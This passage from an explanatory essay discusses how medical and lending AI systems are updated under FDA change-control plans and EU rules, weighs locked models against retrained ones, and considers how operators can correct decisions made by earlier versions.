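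A real device, Fibresolve, went through a similar process. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that Fibresolve's makers retrained it under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share without it whom it clears). The makers used each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one for particular groups.

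### Forty-three plans among 794 devices

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices they identified as authorised between 2023 and 2025 had such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that for 72% of the plans, public documents described all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. The researchers called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was discouraging makers.

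*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with change control plans by April 2026, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes were retraining on new data, making the software work with more equipment, or improving the algorithm. The public summaries did not mention continuous monitoring or specify how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained. A maker may have set such limits privately, but a hospital could not use the summaries to check whether the maker had kept to them.

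Both studies count plans, so they don't show how many makers have released an update under a plan. The FDA's guidance doesn't require makers to learn from overrides or complaints, so a maker could retrain its software every year on purchased images and ignore doctors' disagreements with it.

### Locked systems and updated ones

Most medical AI on the market is locked, which means it stays the same until the maker releases a new, controlled version. With a locked system, testers know that the version they examined is the one in use, and two people with identical files get the same answer, even months apart. Retraining can also make a model worse in ways nobody tested for, as happened with ChatGPT in April 2025.

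Supporters of updating can reply that consistency has little value when the answer is wrong. Robodebt applied the same averaging rule for years, and each further debt repeated a known error. A locked model can also become less accurate while its code stays the same. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change, and that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell static models anyway. A proposed EU reform would add change-control plans to the rules for medical devices, but the plans would cover only changes that makers can anticipate.

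Defenders of locking can answer that a maker should monitor its system and submit a new version when accuracy falls, but this works only if somebody notices the fall. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because such decline is not a reportable event.

Locking a system after release is easier to justify when it prevents general retraining than when it prevents the repair of a known fault. Suppose a lender's model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions and a retrained version makes 900. The retrained version might correct 300 of the old errors but wrongly decide 200 applications that the old one got right. By contrast, if the lender stops counting paid-off loans as debts, it removes an error without making anyone's file less accurate.

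Scheduled releases with preset tests keep much of the benefit of locking, because the model stays fixed between releases. But they are too slow for correcting serious faults. An operator that knows a rule is unlawful or dangerous should suspend it immediately and send the affected cases to people, even if the replacement takes months to test.

### People who were judged by the old version

An update helps later applicants but does not reverse earlier refusals. Article 20 of the AI Act concerns the system itself and does not require anyone to reopen its past decisions. The FDA goes a little further, suggesting that makers address in their plans whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model, whether patients and users will get the results, and how they will report clinically important differences. It does not require makers to rerun any data.

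When an operator finds a definite fault, it should correct all the affected decisions without waiting for appeals. Suppose the bank discovers that it counted paid-off loans as debts for 400 refused applicants, and that 250 of them would otherwise have qualified. It should correct all 400 records, tell the applicants, and offer the 250 a loan on the original terms if they can still afford one. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and reimbursing them for the extra interest would be a better remedy than a second loan.

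General retraining calls for more caution. If the lender reran its 10,000 old cases on the improved model, 500 answers would change, and 200 of those changes would be new mistakes. A changed answer therefore justifies having a person review the case, but not reversing the decision automatically. The lender should keep existing loans in place even if the new model would have refused them, because the borrowers have relied on the money.

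In medicine, a changed result can be most urgent when it is worse for the patient. If the new version finds signs of cancer in a patient whom the old one cleared, the patient needs to know once a doctor has checked the result. Rechecking old X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes would usually be pointless, since most of the tubes will have been removed or replaced.

To reopen decisions, an operator needs the original inputs and a record of which version of the system handled each case. Privacy rules may require it to delete personal data eventually, so it should allow for later corrections when it sets the retention period. If it has deleted the inputs but can still contact the people affected, it can tell them about the fault and give them a new deadline to appeal.
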